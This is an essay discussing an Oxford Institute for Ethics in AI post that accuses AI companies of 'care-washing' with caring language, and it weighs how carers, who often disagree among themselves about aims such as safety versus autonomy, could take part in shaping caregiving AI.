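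In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, a July 2026 post for Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney accused AI companies of taking on the moral authority of carers without involving carers. One of their examples is Anthropic's constitution, which refers to genuine care. They fear "care-washing", in which kind words disguise practices such as keeping vulnerable people talking to a chatbot and collecting their data. They also worry that people will come to accept simulated company as care, and that governments will spend less on carers because AI seems to meet their needs.

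*Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* shows that companies use this language, but not that carers have lost money or support because of it. The post concedes that the language might make care more visible and that AI can help carers. Its argument about participation is stronger. An open invitation to comment favours organisations with staff and time, which carers often lack. Emmer De Albuquerque Green bases this view on two years of work with people who give and receive care in England.

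The institute has three initiatives, so it also has an interest in the remedy it recommends. The Caregiving AI Responsibility Initiative, run with the American organisation FamTech.org, is drafting minimum standards for companies. The AI Alliance in Care brings people in the sector together to share good practice and make recommendations. Civic AI, developed with Taiwan's Audrey Tang, is the most theoretical. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, adds two principles to Tronto's four virtues: solidarity and "symbiosis", which includes knowing when a system has done enough. The institute calls the framework unfinished. Its principles would require a developer to consult both the father and the daughter, but they don't settle what to do if the two still disagree.

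Carers also disagree among themselves. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in *The Social Science of Caregiving*, describe three aims that can lead carers to different choices. If a father insists on staying in a house that is no longer safe, a carer who puts his well-being first might press him to move. One who puts his wishes first might help him stay, and one who wants to restore his independence might fit handrails and a stairlift.

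This disagreement doesn't defeat the carers' claim, since experts and voters disagree too. But a developer can't ask one carers' organisation for "the carers' view". The developer should record the split and ask why carers disagree, because a carer who favours moving may have seen a parent fall. To decide anything with authority, carers would need fair selection and a voting rule, like anyone else, and probably someone to cover for them while they took part.

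They may also agree on more than their advice suggests. Gopnik and colleagues conclude that all successful care involves a commitment to the well-being and autonomy of the person cared for, along with recognition and fair pay for carers and support from public institutions. These principles are too general to decide whether the father should move, but carers on both sides could reject an answer reached without asking what he wanted, or one that gave no weight to the time his daughter would spend caring for him.
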